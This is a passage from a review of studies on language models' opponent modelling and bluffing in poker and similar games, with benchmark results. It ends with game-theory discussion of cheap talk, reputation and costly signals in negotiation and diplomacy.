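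For 20 of the games, three language models wrote complete strategies, which a computer played exactly as written. Five models played against these strategies after reading a full description of them, and three of the five also played without the description. On the same deals, having the description improved results by an average of 0.72 chips a game (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). The gain was 0.87 chips for GPT-5.4, 0.90 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.45 for Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B, but only GPT-5.4's was statistically significant on its own.

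Five of the games were small enough for the researchers to calculate the best and worst responses to each program. They scored the models on a scale where the worst response gets 0 and the best gets 1.

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | Not played |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | Not played |
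| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 result from chance in the deals. The first four models came close to fully exploiting a strategy they could read.

GPT-5.4 could have scored 0.81 against hidden strategies through sound general play, without working out its opponent's strategy. Against an opponent who calls 70% of the time in the one-bet game, the best response is to bet every winner and never bluff, which earns $85 on average. The worst is to check every winner and bluff with every worthless hand, which earns $30. Equilibrium play uses no information about the opponent, yet it earns $75, which is 0.82 of the way from the worst result to the best.

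Llama seems to have a different weakness, which is using information about the opponent. It scored no better on these five games when it was given the opponent's strategy. Its confidence intervals are wide, but the untrained Qwen model also failed to act on its own predictions. Better predictions may therefore do little to help weaker models.

### Does thinking about the opponent pay?

Shadarevian and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote before they moved. Another language model graded 9,778 of these passages on how much they considered the opponent. A passage scored 0 if it ignored the opponent, 2 if it predicted the opponent's likely action, and 3 if it considered what the opponent expected the player to do. The grading model also scored the passages on reasoning about the player's own cards and planning for later rounds.

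Models that reasoned more about their own cards won more in games where private information mattered most, and models that planned further ahead won more in games where the best move depended on what happened later. Reasoning about the opponent brought no similar advantage in games where the choice of opponent mattered most. The estimated difference in advantage between those games and the games where the choice of opponent mattered least was 0.08 chips per point on the grading scale, with a standard error of 0.21. Judges from three model families gave the same result.

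These associations can't show that any kind of reasoning caused the winnings. The experiment also gave the models little reason to think about the opponent. Every tournament match was a single deal, and the models didn't remember earlier deals or know whom they were playing. A player in that position has only a few actions and a general idea of how opponents behave to go on.

One of the simplest bluffing games has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. If the other player bets, the player with the queen knows that the bet is either a king or a bluff with the jack. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra both worked out the equilibrium, in which a player bets every king and bluffs with nine of every thirteen jacks. About 41% of bets are then bluffs, and calling with the queen earns the same on average as folding.

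In the tournament, however, players who bet almost always had the king. GPT-5.4 folded its queens, which happened to be right. GPT-6 Astra bluffed with the jack against Llama and lost six chips each time, because Llama always called with the queen. Astra ranked first over all 50 games but did worse than average in this one. It had the equilibrium bluffing rate, but a single deal gave it no way to learn that this opponent never folded.

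Strong models could do well in the tournament without predicting their opponents. In 27 games that the researchers could solve, five of the strongest models roughly broke even against an equilibrium opponent. The match results therefore suggest only that thinking about an unknown opponent during a single deal doesn't noticeably help. The researchers didn't test whether a model could work out its opponent over repeated play.

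### Keeping notes on opponents

In a longer match, a model has earlier hands to learn from. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play Texas hold'em against each other in 20 sessions of 100 hands each. In half of the sessions, the players could write notes between hands and read them later. They received guidance on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

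The researchers distinguished ordinary bluffs from bluffs that a player made because it predicted the opponent would fold. In one example, a player noted that an opponent named Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", the third of the four betting rounds. It then raised with a nine and a six in three consecutive rounds until Doyle folded.

| Players | Hands with an ordinary bluff | Hands with a bluff based on a prediction |
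|---|---|---|
| Notes and poker guidance | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Notes only | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| Poker guidance only | 14.0% | 0% |
| Neither | 19.8% | 0% |

This is good evidence that a language model with notes will describe its opponents and cite those descriptions as reasons to bluff. Nobody had told the players to deceive anyone. Lin and Hou also found that players with notes changed their style more after they first described an opponent than players without notes did at arbitrary points in a session. A further statistical test of this difference was not significant.

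The descriptions weren't reliably correct. The researchers checked 56 of them against how the opponents had played, and 31 (55.4%) were right about the direction in which an opponent differed from the others, which is well within what guessing would produce. The descriptions still seemed to contain some real information, because players used stronger wording about opponents whose play was more unusual.

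A bluff based on a note this unreliable is worth little. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to fold 70% or 30% of the time to a pot-sized bet of $100, and a player has a note that he folds easily. If such notes were always right, her bluff would earn $40 on average. If they are right 55.4% of the time, she should expect him to fold 52% of the time, and the bluff is worth about $4.

The players also formed opinions quickly. They typically described an opponent as aggressive or passive within seven hands, and by hand 15 they predicted how that opponent would respond to particular situations. Hoehn's program needed about 50 hands even in a three-card game.

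The three players were copies of the same model, which makes the 55.4% hard to interpret. If they all played similarly, most differences between them would be due to luck, and even a careful observer would struggle to describe them correctly. Notes might be more accurate in a game with several different models or with people. On the other hand, a player facing a copy of itself could predict its opponent's move from what it would do in the same position, which wouldn't work against a different model or a person.

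The comparison between players with and without notes is also weaker than it looks. The researchers graded the notes to measure how well players modelled their opponents, so players who couldn't write notes had little chance to show such a model. The instructions also differed, allowing one group to write files and forbidding the other to. Players without poker guidance were also told to track their opponents, so the behaviour wasn't entirely unprompted. A fairer test would ask both groups to think about their opponents after every hand and let only one group keep the results.

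The experiment can't show whether notes help a player win, because either everyone at a table had notes or no one did, and one player's gain was another's loss. To test this, researchers would have to put players with and without notes at the same table.

Better notes may require training. *From Player to Master* (2026) trains a model to write advice for itself between games. In an example from two-player limit hold'em, the model concludes from two hands that the opponent raises too much, and recommends not folding to his raises. Two hands are too few to justify that advice, since the opponent may simply have been dealt good cards both times. A player who followed it would call every bluff, but would also pay off every strong hand.

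### Recognizing a strategy from the outside

A model that plays a game has to learn about its opponent while choosing its own actions. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Observer, Not Player*, removed the need to choose actions by having models watch 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors between two programs. The models could see up to 50 recent rounds. After ten rounds, they began to name the strategy each program was using, from a list of 19. The table shows how often they named both correctly.

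| Match | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rock against always paper | 57.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Two players with different fixed mixtures | 41.5% | 0% | 0% |
| A player who reacts to the other | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |

OpenAI's o3 did fairly well when both programs chose their moves with fixed probabilities. It counted the moves and looked for the nearest match on the list. GPT-4o-mini sometimes contradicted itself, for example by noting that a player preferred paper and then choosing a strategy biased towards rock.

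None of the models could identify the player who reacted to its opponent's moves. Counting moves wouldn't reveal this strategy, because a player who copies or counters varied moves will also play a varied mixture. An observer has to compare each move with the other player's previous one. In the same way, a bluffer could know that an opponent folds half the time without noticing that he calls whenever he has just seen a bluff.

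All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and naming both strategies at once is a strict test. A model could also predict the next move well without choosing the right name from the list. The results are more useful for showing what counting misses than for measuring what current models can do.

### Longer matches against varied opponents

Opponents that never vary their play are the easiest to read. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) put six language models at eight-player tables with a program that bet all its chips whenever it could and another that folded whenever it could. Over 1,000 hands, all six models made money, and about 99% of their combined winnings came from the all-in program. The models folded between 80% and 90% of the time, more often than in games without these two programs.

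The models clearly coped with an opponent who bet all his chips on every hand, but they may not have needed to recognize his strategy. Folding weak hands and calling with very strong ones is sensible against almost anyone who bets everything. A player who recognized the strategy could also call with fairly good hands that they would fold against a more careful opponent. The overall fold rate doesn't show whether the models made that adjustment.

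Testing a model against a wider range of opponents makes it easier to tell whether it can work out what they will do. *SAGE* (2026) uses Leduc hold'em, where the deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Some opponents follow fixed rules, while others are language models told to play in a certain style. A "nit" plays only kings and folds everything else, and a "calling station" calls any bet. If a player has a jack, two of the other five cards are kings, so a first bluff should make the nit fold 60% of the time. It should almost never work against the calling station. A model that can read its opponents should therefore start bluffing the nit and stop bluffing the calling station. The researchers would have to check that the opponents followed their instructions, because a language model told never to fold may still fold.

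*Game Arena* (2026) has far more hands. Ten models played each other in pairs, with 20,000 hands for each pair and 900,000 in total. In each episode, a model received a full written record of the earlier hands, with instructions to play the equilibrium strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. A decision that comes up once in 50 hands would come up 400 times in 20,000. If the record covers all those hands, that is about enough to tell a 50% fold rate from 43%.

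A high win rate could come from good general play rather than from reading the opponent. Researchers would have to repeat the matches without giving the model the record of earlier hands to find out how much it gains from reading its opponent. It would be better still to ask the model before each bet how likely the opponent is to fold.

### Do the studies disagree?

Lin and Hou conclude that memory enables a language model to understand its opponents, while Xie and his co-authors found that notes didn't reliably improve forecasts. Their measurements are fairly compatible, though. Lin and Hou measured whether models make predictions about opponents and act on them, and found that they do. But the models' descriptions of opponents were close to guessing in accuracy. GPT-5.4's estimates of its opponents' beliefs in hide-and-seek were also poor.

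GENSTRAT's tournament showed no benefit, but this doesn't contradict either study, because its players had almost no evidence to reason from. GPT-5.4 made good use of correct information both in GENSTRAT's test with disclosed strategies and in hide-and-seek. The games are very different, so this is the best-supported finding about the stronger models.

Inference may not be the harder task for every model. Llama and the small Qwen model also had trouble using information, and both are much weaker than the models people would now choose for the job. GPT-6 Astra and the other models added to GENSTRAT in September 2026 didn't play against the programmed strategies, so the most recent systems may be better at inference than these results suggest.

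For now, the evidence favours giving a strong language model an estimate of the opponent's fold probability instead of asking it to work it out from a list of past hands. A frequency count or one of the Bayesian methods can supply the estimate. In poker, a few lines of code could then decide whether to bluff, so the language model would be most useful where the rules are unfamiliar or the opponent's past behaviour is recorded only in words.

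## How well do language models bluff at poker?

The best evidence comes from long matches against programs that play close to equilibrium. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had each language model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against one such program, GTO Wizard AI. All of the models lost. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 lost the least, at 16 big blinds per 100 hands, while the much older GPT-4 lost 136. These scores measure overall play, though, so a model could score fairly well without bluffing at the right rate.

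Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The model received the cards and betting as text and had no calculator or other tools. Because luck has a large effect on poker results, the researchers adjusted the scores with a method called AIVAT. Suppose a player has an 80% chance of winning a $200 pot with one card to come. AIVAT credits her with about $160, her expected share, whether she wins or loses. It also corrects for the random choices of the opponent, GTO Wizard AI, because the probabilities behind them are known. The corrections average zero, so they favour neither side. They make 5,000 hands as informative as about 50,000 unadjusted ones. GPT-5.4 finished its match ahead by 29 bb/100 in actual chips, but its adjusted score was −17.8 bb/100.

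The table also includes two newer models that *PokerSkill* tested against the same program, and two simple strategies for comparison.

| Player | Date of score | Adjusted result (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April–May 2026 | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | March 2026 | −16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April–May 2026 | −17.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | −30.8 |
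| Grok 4 | March 2026 | −60.0 |
| Always folds | March 2026 | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2026 | −136.2 |
| Always checks or calls | March 2026 | −241.1 |

The order of the top five is uncertain because their margins of error are several big blinds, and the March paper gives inconsistent margins for some models. GTO Wizard keeps a public leaderboard, where newer models may have better scores than these.

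For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 bb/100 against their usual opponents. Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker competition in 2018, lost 19.4 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI in 2022, slightly more than GPT-5.3 did. The professionals who played Libratus in 2017 lost 14.7 bb/100, which is similar to GPT-5.3's loss but was against a different program, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3 plays as well as a professional.

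### Why their bluffs are predictable

Provost and colleagues found that the models reason about the hand they hold rather than their whole range, which is a particular problem for bluffing. In the one-bet game, with its $100 pot and $100 bet, a player in equilibrium bluffs with half of her worthless hands, even though bluffing and checking with them have the same expected value. A model that evaluates each hand separately and always breaks this tie the same way will bluff with all of its worthless hands or none.

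This mistake costs the model nothing against the equilibrium opponent, but an opponent who noticed it could cut the model's average from $75 a hand to $50 by always calling or always folding. If the model always bluffs, half of its bets are bluffs instead of a third, and that opponent would need to see about 65 called bets to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

GTO Wizard AI plays the same strategy against everyone, so it never makes this adjustment. A player therefore loses money to it by taking actions that would lose against a perfect opponent, but not by taking sound actions too often or too seldom. Provost and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random. They think the models would lose much more to an opponent who could adapt, but they inferred this from how the models play and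 didn't measure it.

Their clearest example is GPT-5.3's play in the big blind before any shared cards appear. When the opponent raises, it re-raises with only its best hands and calls with almost everything else. An observant opponent could fold to every re-raise unless he had a very strong hand. GPT-5.3 would then win less with its best hands and miss chances to bluff. GTO Wizard AI keeps responding as if some of the re-raises were bluffs, so GPT-5.3's best hands win more than they would against an observant opponent.

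The researchers also found that the models mix their actions much less than GTO Wizard AI does. This isn't necessarily a weakness, because if a player bluffs with the right number of hands in each situation, the random deal can provide the needed randomness, as in von Neumann's game. But the models don't seem to keep track of that number.

The instructions may have encouraged this. Each model was told to maximize its expected value against a program that tries to play an equilibrium. A player who believes her opponent plays this way has no reason to balance her bluffs. A fairer test of whether models can hide their bluffs would use an opponent that learns and include that fact in the instructions.

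Language models behaved similarly in Liar's Poker, another bluffing game, in which players take turns making higher and higher claims about the digits in everyone's hidden hands. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models chose their bids by calculating probabilities, without randomizing, and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. Each model's bids were closely related to its hand and gave the other model useful information. A bluff should work well against a player who takes every claim at face value. Llama had the opposite weakness in GENSTRAT's three-card game, where it called every bet when it held a queen, so we can't assume that all language models fold too easily or that they all call too often.

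### Misread cards

Some mistakes come earlier, when the model reads its cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by getting wrong whether the two cards shared a suit. In all five published examples of this mistake, which come from GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the second card was a spade. The benchmark writes the nine of spades as "9s", while players write "Q9s" for a queen and a nine of the same suit. The models may have confused the two notations. If so, writing the cards differently would prevent many of these errors.

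Other misreadings are more serious. Claude Opus 4.5 once considered representing a king because it thought the shared cards included two kings, when there was only one. That left three kings for a player to hold, rather than two, so the model was judging the bluff's credibility from the wrong cards. It eventually checked. *PokerSkill* describes a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 had three fours but thought it had a king and a queen with no pair. A model that makes this mistake might think it is bluffing when it bets a very good hand.

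### When the action contradicts the reasoning

A model can also assess its cards correctly and then act against its own conclusion. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning of several models in Leduc hold'em and two-player limit Texas hold'em. A small Qwen2.5 model generated an explanation that a ten and a three were weak and that folding was best, but then raised. The raise would look like a bluff to anyone who saw only the model's cards and bets, but its explanation gave no reason to expect the opponent to fold.

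The models also often relied on rules of thumb instead of working out ranges and odds, and they often got basic facts wrong. For example, GPT-4o favored folding a king and a ten because it rated the hand as weak, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning.

Another language model graded 20 pieces of reasoning from each model on a scale from 0 to 2. In Leduc, the small Qwen model scored 0.18 for factual accuracy and 1.53 for acting on its own reasoning, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 1.56 and 1.85. Factual errors were therefore a bigger problem for both models than acting against their own reasoning. These models are much older and weaker than those in the GTO Wizard test, and 20 examples is a small sample, so the scores may be a poor guide to current models.

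Dai and colleagues then tried to improve a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They first trained it on about 5,000 examples that paired a solver's actions with professional-style explanations, then used reinforcement learning to reward good actions. They also built ToolPoker, a version that gets the equilibrium action and the relevant odds from a solver before it answers. Each result in the table is the total for 100 games against a program based on counterfactual regret minimization.

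| Version of the model | Leduc hold'em (chips) | Limit Texas hold'em (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | −68.5 | −101.0 |
| Trained on expert reasoning and solver rewards | −34.0 | −70.2 |
| ToolPoker, with access to a solver | −3.0 | −5.0 |

Training without the solver improved how professional the model sounded more than how well it played. In Leduc, its score for avoiding rules of thumb rose from 0.95 to 1.93, while its factual accuracy score rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. With the solver, it played about as well as its opponents, losing 3 or 5 chips in 100 games. Losses that small could easily be luck, although the researchers attribute them to occasional mistakes in calling the solver.

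ToolPoker is a good way to get sound bluffs from a weak model, but the solver decides when to bluff, so the result doesn't show that the model has learned to choose bluffs or predict folds.

### Giving the model expert advice

*PokerSkill* leaves the final decision to the language model but gives it detailed guidance for each situation. Ordinary code reads the cards, classifies the hand and the betting so far, and selects the relevant advice from a library written by experienced players. The model then usually chooses from a short list of reasonable actions.

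| Player | Without guidance (bb/100) | With guidance (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |

Each guided version played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI in April and May 2026. The gains for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are more than twice their standard errors. The gain for Claude Opus 4.7 is less certain because its guided result has a margin of error of 6.4 bb/100.

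Before the last round, the guidance selects bluffs by giving each hand an "attack budget", which limits how much the model can bet with it. A weak draw, which has little chance of improving into a good hand, gets a budget of at most 1, while a strong draw gets 4 or more. A quarter-pot bet uses 0.5, and a pot-sized bet uses 1.25. The model can therefore make one or two small bets with a weak draw, but not a large one. Hands with no pair that might still win at showdown get no budget, so the model checks them.

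On the last round, the model can bluff with a worthless hand, whatever its budget. Under the guidance, it should prefer a hand containing a blocker, a card that makes it less likely the opponent has a hand strong enough to call. Suppose three of the shared cards are spades and the opponent will call only with two more spades, for a flush. If the bluffer has no spades, the opponent could hold any of 45 pairs of spades. If the bluffer has the ace of spades, only 36 pairs are left. Suppose the opponent could also hold any of 55 hands that he would fold, and that all his possible hands are equally likely. Holding the ace then raises the probability that he folds from 55% to about 60%, which raises the expected value of a pot-sized bluff into a $100 pot from $10 to about $21.

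A good bluffing hand should also not contain cards that the opponent is likely to hold when he folds. The betting must be consistent too, so the model should bluff only if it would have played a strong hand the same way. These rules help the model choose which hands to bluff with, but the instructions about how many hands to bluff with are inconsistent. The model still has to decide whether to bluff with its current hand.

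One published hand shows how much GPT-5.5's play depended on the guidance. GPT-5.5 was in the big blind with the five and four of clubs. Its opponent raised and it re-raised, giving only "GTO range table" as its reason. GPT-5.3 did not make this kind of bluff when it played without guidance. The first three shared cards then gave GPT-5.5 a chance of a straight, and the only action listed in the guidance was to bet a quarter of the pot. It bet 5 big blinds into a pot of 18. A pure bluff of that size breaks even if the opponent folds 22% of the time, and a hand that may still improve needs fewer folds. GPT-5.5's stated reason was that the bet would apply pressure, but it gave no estimate of how often the opponent would fold.

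### Knowing and applying

*PokerSkill* argues that language models already know a lot about poker and mainly need help choosing which principle applies to a decision. Without guidance, the same models can explain pot odds and blockers but still play badly. The rules that guide them also aren't enough by themselves. A program with no language model that always took the first action the rules listed lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands, the same as GPT-5.5 without the rules. GPT-5.5 with the rules lost less than half as much.

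This is good evidence that the model's judgment adds something to the rules. However, always taking the first action on the list is crude, so a more sophisticated program might have played better with the same rules.

This result is weaker evidence that the models already had the knowledge. The code prevents them from misreading their cards, and the tables for the first betting round list how often to take each action with each hand, which may be new information for the models. The guidance also removes many bad actions before the models choose. Researchers could separate these effects by giving one version only a correct description of the cards, another only the strategic advice, and a third only the shorter list of actions.

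The framework doesn't consult a solver during play, but it still depends on what people have learned from solvers. Its developers say that solver study informed the library, and at least one of them is an experienced player who spent years studying equilibrium strategy. The result therefore shows that a model can apply expert advice in the right situations, but it doesn't show that the model could have discovered the strategy itself.

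In the hands where they lost the most, guided models still sometimes chose the wrong bet size or made a series of bets that didn't work as a plan. For example, a model might bet on two rounds, as its budget allowed, and then have to fold to a raise on the last.

### Playing against each other

A model that loses heavily to an equilibrium program can still beat other language models. In Kaggle's *Game Arena*, published in September 2026, ten models available in February played 180,000 hands each. Grok 4 came third, winning 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9. Against the equilibrium program GTO Wizard AI, Grok 4 had lost about as much as a player who folds every hand. The two tests used different instructions, but the contrast suggests that Grok 4 won in *Game Arena* mostly because its opponents played badly.

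The two models played every sequence of cards twice, switching seats the second time, which reduced the effect of luck. Both players' cards were revealed after every hand, even if someone folded, so successful bluffs didn't stay hidden as they usually do in ordinary poker.

Showing the cards makes it easier for models to learn about each other, but they have little time to learn. The researchers split each 20,000-hand match into blocks of 100 hands, and the written record restarts with each block. A decision that comes up once in 50 hands would appear only about twice in the record, which is too few for a model to estimate a fold rate by counting.

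Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) tested 17 models at ten-player tables over 20,000 hands, in 100-hand games. In the December 2025 results, GPT-5.2 came first and Google's Gemini 3 Flash third. Results varied so much between games that the same model could finish first in one seating and go out early in another.

Successful models had very different styles. After the first betting round, 57.2% of Grok 4.1 Fast's actions were bets or raises, the highest share of any model. Gemini 3 Flash bet much less often. Llama 4 Maverick did badly by playing many hands, seldom betting, and often folding after putting money in the pot.

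These statistics don't show how often the models bluffed, because an aggressive player might be betting mostly good hands. The share of showdowns a model wins, which Vals AI also reports, is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the opponent in the one-bet game calls half of all bets. A player who never bluffs and one who bluffs with half of her worthless hands both average $75 a hand, but when the opponent calls, the first always wins and the second wins only two thirds of the time.

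### Counting the bluffs

Few studies report how often models bluff, how often their opponents call, or whether the models expected the call. Lin and Hou counted the bluffs that players with notes made because they predicted a fold. The most detailed count is in *Poker Arena*, by Singla, Garg and Singh (2026). They had seven models play 1,000 hands together in June 2026 or earlier. They counted a bet or raise as a bluff if it came after the first three shared cards were dealt and the player had less than a 35% chance of winning. The bluff succeeded if everyone else folded.

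Grok 4 had the highest bluffing score, but it bluffed only six times, which was 5.5% of its bets and raises at that stage. Four of the bluffs succeeded. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. The published example doesn't include the bet sizes, so we can't tell whether the six bluffs made money overall.

A model can be very aggressive and still bluff too little. Grok 4 made more than three bets or raises for every call, the highest ratio of the seven models. But if bluffs were as rare among its last-round bets as among all its bets, they made up far less than the 25% needed to justify calling a half-pot bet, and its opponents should have folded every hand that could beat only a bluff.

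Singla and colleagues tested whether bluffs were deliberate by having a language model read the player's reasoning and decide whether the player knew its hand was weak. All six of Grok 4's bluffs passed this test. This rules out accidental bluffs, such as the small Qwen model's raise with a ten and a three, but it doesn't show that Grok 4 expected a fold or had good reason to expect one.

The bluffing score is hard to interpret. It combines success, intention and the shared cards with a term that compares weak calls with bluffs, and that term can rise when a model bluffs less often. The score also didn't predict who won. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most chips (15,730), and Grok 4 came second with 3,705. Only Claude's gain and Kimi K2's large loss were clearly more than luck.

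*Poker Arena* also measures how varied a model's actions are in each position and betting round, but this isn't a good test of whether its bluffs are predictable. In the one-bet game, a player who bets every winner and checks every worthless hand bets exactly half the time. Her actions are as varied as two actions can be, yet they completely reveal her hand. A better test would measure how much an observer can learn about the cards from the betting.

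*Game Arena* already has much of the data for a better study. It records every card and action, and it prompts models to explain their decisions using concepts such as fold equity, the part of a bet's value that comes from the chance of a fold. If a model bluffed on 5% of its 180,000 hands, researchers would have 9,000 bluffs, enough to measure its overall success rate to within about one percentage point. They could then compare that rate with the rate needed to break even at each bet size.

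## What changes when the bluff is a claim or a threat in a negotiation?

Unlike a poker player, a negotiator can say almost anything, often without staking money on it, and her loss isn't always her opponent's gain. She also doesn't know the payoffs, so she has to estimate what a deal is worth to her opponent and what he will do without one, as well as his habits.

Suppose a seller would accept $100 for a used machine and expects to settle at $120. She falsely claims that another buyer has offered $140. If the buyer believes her, he pays $140 and she gains $20. If he challenges her, she backs down and they settle at $110, so she loses $10. If there is a 60% chance that he believes her, her average gain from the claim is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = $8. This is the basic bluff formula with a pot of $20 and a bet of $10, and the claim breaks even if he believes her a third of the time.

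Suppose every challenge exposes the lie, and lost credibility costs the seller another $25 in later deals. Each challenge then costs her $35, the claim is worth −$2 on average, and the buyer must believe her 64% of the time for her to break even. Unlike a poker player, who knows the size of her bet, the seller can only guess at the $25.

A claim can also fail because the buyer believes it. A buyer who can pay at most $130 will walk away from a seller who seems to have an offer of $140. She loses the $20 she would have made above her minimum, and he loses the $10 he would have saved. Suppose a quarter of the buyers who believe her leave for this reason. Then 45% of buyers pay, 15% leave and 40% challenge her, so the claim is worth only +$2, even if exposure has no later consequences. If no buyer's limit is below $130, a claimed offer of $130 with the same 60% chance of being believed would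 also be worth +$2, without losing any deals.

To choose between these claims, she needs an estimate of the buyer's limit. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a negotiating agent that updates this estimate only when the buyer rejects a price. It ignores counteroffers, because a buyer might offer $105 whatever his limit is. The agent treats a rejection as proof that the buyer's limit is below that price, which seems too strong. A buyer who expects a better price in the next round may reject one within his limit.

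### When talk costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the listener can't check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a message can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things. In equilibrium, the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof, but the result stands.

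For example, a contractor knows how long a job will take, and every length from 0 to 100 days is equally likely. The client wants to allow exactly the right time, while the contractor wants ten days more than he needs. If the client believed exact figures, the contractor would add ten days to each, so she can't trust them. But she can believe him if he says only whether the job will take more or less than 30 days. She then allows 65 days for a long job and 15 for a short one, the middle of each range. If he needs exactly 30 days, he would like 40, which is equally far from both. He prefers 15 days if the job is shorter than that and 65 if it is longer, so he gains nothing by lying.

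Sobel and Crawford show that messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. The contractor could credibly distinguish three ranges if he wanted only five extra days, but nothing he said would be believable if he wanted 25 or more.

A seller haggling over a price is in this last position, because she wants more money whatever her alternatives are. If claiming to have a $140 offer raised the price, every seller would claim one, so a buyer who understands this ignores the claim. Fearon reaches the same conclusion about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. If an announcement doesn't affect either side's payoffs, a rival who isn't choosing at random makes the same demand whatever is announced. He notes an exception from earlier work by Farrell and Gibbons, in which such announcements can credibly signal that someone is willing to negotiate seriously.

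People do believe claims that carry no penalty for lying, however. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) explains this by allowing some players to reason less deeply than others. Its main example is the Allies' 1944 decision to feint at Calais and land in Normandy. In some versions of the model, rational players' lies fool the less sophisticated players but not other rational players.

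The seller's 60% could therefore be the share of buyers who take claims literally. Her lie earns $8 on average even if the other 40% always see through it, and it stops being profitable once that share falls below a third. Lies about intentions are harder to judge, because a listener might assume the opposite of whatever he hears. An attacker who expects most defenders to assume the opposite should announce her real target.

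A listener may also know how often the speaker bluffs without being able to tell which claims are false. The agent in the *Game-Theoretic Solvers* paper uses a formula for this case. A seller offers a product each round, which is good with probability p and bad otherwise. A good one is worth v to the buyer, and a bad one is worth u, which is less than the price. The seller recommends every good product and a share q of the bad ones, where

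q = p(v − price) / [(1 − p)(price − u)].

Suppose the price is $100, good products are worth $120, bad ones are worth $60, and half of them are good. Then q is one half, and a third of the recommendations are bluffs, the same share as in the one-bet game with a pot-sized bet. A recommended product is worth $100 on average, so the buyer does equally well by buying or passing. If he always buys, the seller sells in 75% of rounds, compared with 50% if she recommends only good products, while the buyer's average gain is zero instead of $10 a round.

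This works only if the buyer can learn q and the seller keeps to it. In a single round, the seller would always recommend a bad product, so the buyer would have no reason to listen.

### Reputation

A threat can work for a long time even if the person making it would probably lose by carrying it out. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, study a firm that faces a series of possible rivals, one in each market. If a rival enters, the firm can share the market or start a price war. Suppose a rival gains half a unit if the firm shares and loses half a unit if the firm fights, and fighting costs the firm one unit more than sharing.

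If everyone is certain of these payoffs, the threat to fight deters no one. The firm has no reason to fight in the last market, since no later rivals will see it, so the last rival enters. Because fighting in the second-to-last market can't deter that rival, the firm has no reason to fight there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market.

In one example, Kreps and Wilson add a small doubt: rivals think there is a 10% chance that the firm actually benefits from fighting. With 20 markets, the first 17 rivals now stay out. If an early rival did enter, even a firm that loses money by fighting would fight, because giving way once would reveal its weakness to all later rivals.

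The threat weakens as fewer markets remain. With three markets left, a weak firm would fight only a third of the time. The rival faces a 40% chance of a fight (the 10% chance that the firm is strong, plus a third of the other 90%). Entering therefore earns him 0.1 units on average, so he enters. If the firm fights him, the next rival raises his estimate of the chance that the firm is strong from 10% to 25%.

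Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, get much the same result when rivals merely suspect that the firm follows a fixed rule of fighting or sharing. They find that a reputation is worth more, and justifies larger losses, the more often the firm can use it. When there is only one rival, that rival can call the firm's bluff by entering, because the firm will then prefer to share.

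The seller's $25 depends on the same things. In her last deal, lost credibility no longer matters, so the false claim is worth +$8 again. In the models, later opponents see what happened earlier, but many negotiations are confidential, so a lie exposed in one may never affect the next.

### Threats and costly signals

Bluffing can prevent an agreement even when both sides are rational. In an example from Fearon, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is sure it would win, each insists on at least $80, and no split satisfies both. They could correct these expectations by sharing what they know about their strength, but both have a reason to exaggerate, so neither can believe the other.

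Honest warnings can also fail when the other side knows there is an incentive to bluff. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Fearon argues that German leaders gave such statements little weight, whether or not they were honest, because they knew Russia had an incentive to misrepresent its position.

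*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) argues that a signal is informative only if it is costly in a way that might put off a side with less resolve. A state can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilizing troops. It can also tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down, for example by making a public promise that voters will remember. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the second idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s.

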